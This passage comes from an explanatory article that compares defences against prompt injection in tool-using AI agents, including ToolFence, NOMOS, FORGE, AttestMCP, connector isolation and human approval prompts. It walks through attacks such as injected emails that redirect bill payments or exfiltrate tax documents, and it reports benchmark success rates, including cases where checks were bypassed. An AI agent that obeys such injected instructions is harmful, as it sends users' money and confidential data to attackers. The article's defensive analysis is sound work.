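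2. The permission also restricts the sensitive inputs. If the request gives a value, the agent must use exactly that value. If the agent has to look the value up, the permission names the tool and the field it must come from.
3. When the agent proposes a call, an ordinary program compares it with the permissions. No language model takes part in this comparison, so an attacker's text can't talk its way past it.
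4. If everything matches, the call goes ahead and uses up part of the permission. A second, identical payment fails.

If Ruth types the nursery's account number into her request, a payment to any other account fails. If she only writes "pay the nursery's latest bill", the permission can at most require the number to come from the bill. That still stops the stranger, whose number is in a different email. It wouldn't stop someone who had broken into the nursery's mailbox and sent Ruth a bill with a false account number, because that number would come from the bill, as the permission requires.

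On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models tested. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a timed subset, it raised the average run time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier system that turns each request into a program and tracks every value in it, also stopped all the attacks, but it averaged 81.7 seconds per run and completed only 43.1% of the harmless tasks.

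Most of ToolFence's protection comes from its input checks. On another benchmark, which mixes poisoned tool results with poisoned memories, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system with Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the input checks while keeping all the tool restrictions raised that to 24.0%.

The check can't catch an attacker's details when the user's request contains them. In the experiment where ToolFence admitted five of 285 unauthorized calls, all five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. If Ruth copies a fraudster's account number from a convincing letter into her request, the payment will match what she asked for.

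### The trouble with bills

Yu and colleagues take their rules from a written policy rather than from each request. Their system, NOMOS, compiled AgentDojo's banking policy into three rules: the agent may pay only people whom the user named or has paid before, a new password may come only from the user, and the agent may change nothing unless the user asks. A program applies these rules in microseconds.

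Without a defence, 46.5% of the banking attacks succeeded. With the rules, none of 288 did, although the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of them. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, or by four runs out of 48, so chance could account for some of the drop. The rules led to only three refusals in those 48 runs, and two were of a legitimate bill payment. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so the user had neither named the payee nor paid them before.

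Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, another group's system, in which a model writes new rules for each request. It stopped most attacks but let 16 of the 288 through, 12 of them in two tasks about paying a bill. The user hadn't given an account number, so the rules couldn't restrict the payment to the right account, and Progent paid the attacker. When a user asks only to "pay the bill", the bill determines who gets the money, which is also why NOMOS refused the real payee.

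Refusing all looked-up values would make an agent nearly useless. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only by searching, so it has to use a value from a tool result. But a request in the same result to send a copy to another address would go beyond what the user asked for. The paper's system, SARA, records actions and values that outside text has suggested, and looks for separate support for them in the user's request and in earlier authorized calls. In its four main tests, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded. Paying a bill is a harder case than sending the report, because the looked-up value also determines who receives the money.

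Allowing payments to known payees leaves a smaller gap. In 8 of the 288 attacks on NOMOS, the agent responded to an injected payment order by sending money to someone already in the user's history, usually a recent dinner companion. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, which moved $41,250 in total. Only an attacker whom Ruth had paid before could gain from these payments.

### How strict the plan should be

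Shavit's audit of AgentDojo's recorded runs shows what each extra restriction adds. For each task, a model wrote a plan listing the tools the agent could use, the inputs the request already determined, and the required order of the steps. A program then checked the recorded calls against the plan.

| What the plan restricts | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
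|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | none | none |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and inputs | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, inputs and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The success rates include only attacks that reached a harmful step, such as sending or changing something. The full audit missed the first malicious call in 3.3% of attacks, a stricter measure because it includes calls that were only harmless searches.

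Checking inputs more than halved the attacks that remained, and the calls it caught went to review instead of being blocked. Checking the order of calls stopped about two more attacks in a hundred but nearly doubled the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call. Agents often do sensible things in an unexpected order, so this looks like a poor trade for most uses. Always allowing lookups in the user's own accounts helps here, as it did when only tools were restricted. With that change, the version that restricts tools and inputs blocked a call in only 8.8% of harmless tasks, without letting more attacks succeed. Like Shavit's other figures, these come from recorded runs of an older model.

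An input check can also fail because it was carelessly programmed. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, collected 33 working variants of their attacks, some of which hid a second recipient in a list or used an address that resembled a trusted one. A plain list of allowed tools let 27 through, a simple input check 18, and a more careful one six. A check that tied each permission to the task and restricted where confidential data could go let one through. In their simulations, the attacks that got past the strictest check mostly put false content in a call the user had authorized, such as a phishing link in an email that the agent was supposed to send.

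### Tracking where the data came from

An input check can approve an email to a colleague without considering what the agent read before writing it. The second kind of control does consider this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records every message, tool call and result, and which earlier ones could have influenced each new one.

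Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, then opens a confidential file, then tries to email an outside address. FORGE labels the document as untrusted and the file as sensitive. Each label passes to everything the agent produces after reading that source, so the email carries both. A rule written in advance blocks any message with both labels from going to an outside address. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the same email could go out. The rule applies Willison's lethal trifecta to a single action instead of a whole session.

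Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks every consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context. It also stops confidential data from going to anyone not cleared to receive it. In Ruth's case, reading the inbox would block the payment.

The other, called a provenance policy, checks where each input came from. The agent may still pay a bill after reading strangers' email, as long as Ruth asked for a payment and the payee's account comes from her request or from a record that she or the operator maintains. The policy can also check some of the agent's choices. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the program works out from the listing which file is largest and refuses to delete any other.

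The table gives results for GPT-4o. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a weak defence.

| Added defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
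| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

The FIDES policy stopped the agent from completing about half of all tasks, which is too many for a general assistant, though the policy might suit an agent that only reads and reports. The provenance policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks with almost the same security. When there was no attack, its completion rate was still 11 percentage points lower than the tool filter's, but it stopped about two more attacks in a hundred. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but probably isn't for one that sorts newsletters.

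Some attacks were counted as successes even though FORGE had blocked the calls. Without those, the attack success rate was 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. In every remaining success, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user. FORGE had no call to block, because the agent doesn't need a tool to make a recommendation. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned of this kind of attack in 2024.

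Someone also has to write the rules and decide which data are sensitive before the agent starts. In a few runs without the repeated request, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris for an attacker because the provenance policy had no rule limiting the price. Similarly, MCPHunt's data-flow guard missed secrets because they came through a tool it didn't track.

### Keeping enabled connectors apart

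A simpler approach is to restrict all data movement between connectors, regardless of content. Maloyan and Namiot tested two versions against attacks that spread from one server to another. One required the user to approve each flow of data between servers, and the other blocked all such flows.

| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
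| User approves each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flows allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user reduced the attack success rate by about 30 points and task completion by about seven. Moving from there to full isolation reduced the attack success rate by another 23 points, but it also reduced task completion by nearly 26 more. People connect several services to one agent so that it can combine them, and under full isolation Ruth's assistant couldn't even take "Leeds" from her calendar to look up the weather.

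The models date from 2024, so the attack success rates are probably too high for current agents. The drop in completed tasks may have changed less, since even a better model can't complete a task that needs data to move if the software blocks the transfer. A written instruction was not enough to replace that block, at least with those models. When the system prompt told the agent never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, 47.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

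Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension that adds isolation to the Model Context Protocol. Each server would carry a signed certificate stating what it may do, and would sign its messages. The host would mark text from servers so that it couldn't pass as the user's. Data would move between servers only with the user's approval. In their tests, the extension cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added about 8 milliseconds per message.

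The 12.4% may not describe AttestMCP's default setting. By default, AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user about each flow, and cross-server attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time with that setting in the table above. But AttestMCP's reported rate for those attacks is 8.7%, the same as for full isolation. If the researchers measured AttestMCP with all flows blocked, its low attack success rate comes with the 61.8% task completion rate.

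A certificate also doesn't cover what strangers have written in the data a server returns. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop attacks within a single authorized server, and that most of the attacks that still succeeded came through content the agent had legitimately fetched.

### Can users judge approval requests?

The 31.7% figure assumes that users read each request carefully. Anthropic tested whether people do in a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

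A classifier, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Real users may take more care, but they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

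Most people find shell commands harder to read than a question about sharing calendar data, so the 13.6% can't be applied directly to connectors. As a rough guide, though, if users stopped only 13.6% of the attacks that Maloyan and Namiot's careful users stopped, the attack success rate would be about 57%, hardly better than with no isolation.

An attacker can also make the agent keep asking for approval. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 gets through. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, a reviewer with that error rate and unlimited patience, and no other defence, let a severe action through in 92.6% of attacks by a fully compromised model. They suggest that the host automatically refuse all further requests after a set number in one task.

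Human review worked better when a strict program checked actions first. In the same simulations, the program already blocked every severe action, so asking a person to approve them added nothing. Asking for approval of minor actions after the agent had read outside text cut the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of ten. The reviewer saw roughly one request for every two harmless tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues invented the reviewer's behaviour, including a starting accuracy of 90%, so these numbers are better evidence about how the program and human review work together than about how real reviewers behave.

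Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of these rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, but users do seem to read the plans. This suggests asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Choosing the connectors for a task is one such decision, and confirming a payment can be another if the prompt shows Ruth what she needs to know. "You have never paid this account before" would help her more than a string of digits.

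### The controls compared on one request

Ruth's request to pay the nursery's latest bill shows how the controls differ. All five of her connectors are authorized, and she has paid the nursery every month for a year, so its real account is in her payment history. Consider three attacks:

- **Stolen file:** a stranger's email contains an instruction to share her tax documents with him.
- **Switched payee:** a stranger's email gives a false account number for the nursery.
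- **Forged bill:** someone who has broken into the nursery's mailbox sends a bill with a false account number.

The table assumes that each control works as intended.

| Control | Stolen file | Switched payee | Forged bill | Cost to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling only email and the bank | stopped | succeeds | succeeds | flipping switches for each task |
| Tool filter | stopped | succeeds | succeeds | tasks that fail because a tool is missing |
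| Input check: account must come from the bill | stopped | stopped | succeeds | a few seconds and a few failed tasks |
| Input check or provenance policy: payee must be known | stopped | stopped | stopped | entering each new payee herself |
| FIDES policy | stopped | stopped | stopped | the real payment fails too |
| Full isolation of connectors | stopped | stopped | stopped | the real payment fails too |
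| Approving each call | if she notices | if she compares account numbers | if she compares account numbers | a prompt for each call |

The rule about known payees works best for this request because Ruth has paid the nursery before. It would block payment of the first bill from a new plumber, so she would have to type in the plumber's account number, ideally after checking it by phone.

Enabling only two connectors does not stop either payment attack. An attacker could also still steal Ruth's bank statements by sending an email that instructs the agent to send them out through the email connector. A tool filter would prevent this by leaving out the sending tool, and the input checks would block the message because Ruth never asked for one.

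None of the controls stops a false answer. If a hidden line makes the assistant tell Ruth that the nursery is closing next month, the assistant makes no tool call and sends no data out.

### Is disconnecting still worth the trouble?

Someone who trusts these newer controls could argue that Ruth should leave everything connected. A rule against paying unknown accounts works equally well with five connectors or fifty. It applies to every call, including at night, and nobody has to remember to turn it on. It also blocks the payment to the switched payee, which disconnecting tools can't do. Ruth would save up to 40 switches a day, and no task would fail because she left a connector off.

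The newest models strengthen this argument because they leave fewer successful attacks for any control to stop. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automated classifier on. Without the classifier, the average success rate was 0.09%.

Controls on calls and data can fail in ways nobody has listed in advance. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. ToolFence stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but some of AgentLAB's attacks, which were spread over many records, still got past it. FORGE can block only the actions that pass through it, and Check Point found a hidden path out of ChatGPT that nobody had known to watch. A server can also misuse data after an approved call, as postmark-mcp did when it copied its users' email.

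When a control fails, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. As an invented example, suppose that flow controls miss 5% of attacks and that a successful attack exposes the data in every enabled connector, worth v each. With ten connectors enabled, the expected loss per attack is 0.05 × 10v, or 0.5v. With two enabled, it is 0.1v. With two enabled and no flow controls, it is 2v. Flow controls are therefore the better single measure in this example, but using both reduces the loss more than either does alone.

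The benefit of disconnecting is also easier to verify than that of a data-flow policy. After revoking a bank grant, Ruth has to trust only that the bank will reject the revoked token, whereas a data-flow policy requires her to trust that someone wrote the right rules, labelled the right data and intercepted every kind of action.

Ruth can't add ToolFence, NOMOS or FORGE to an assistant that another company runs, because a developer has to build them into the host. She can use the switches and approval settings the assistant offers. For the nursery bill, she could enable only email, ask the assistant for the amount and due date, and pay in her bank's own app, where the nursery is already a saved payee.
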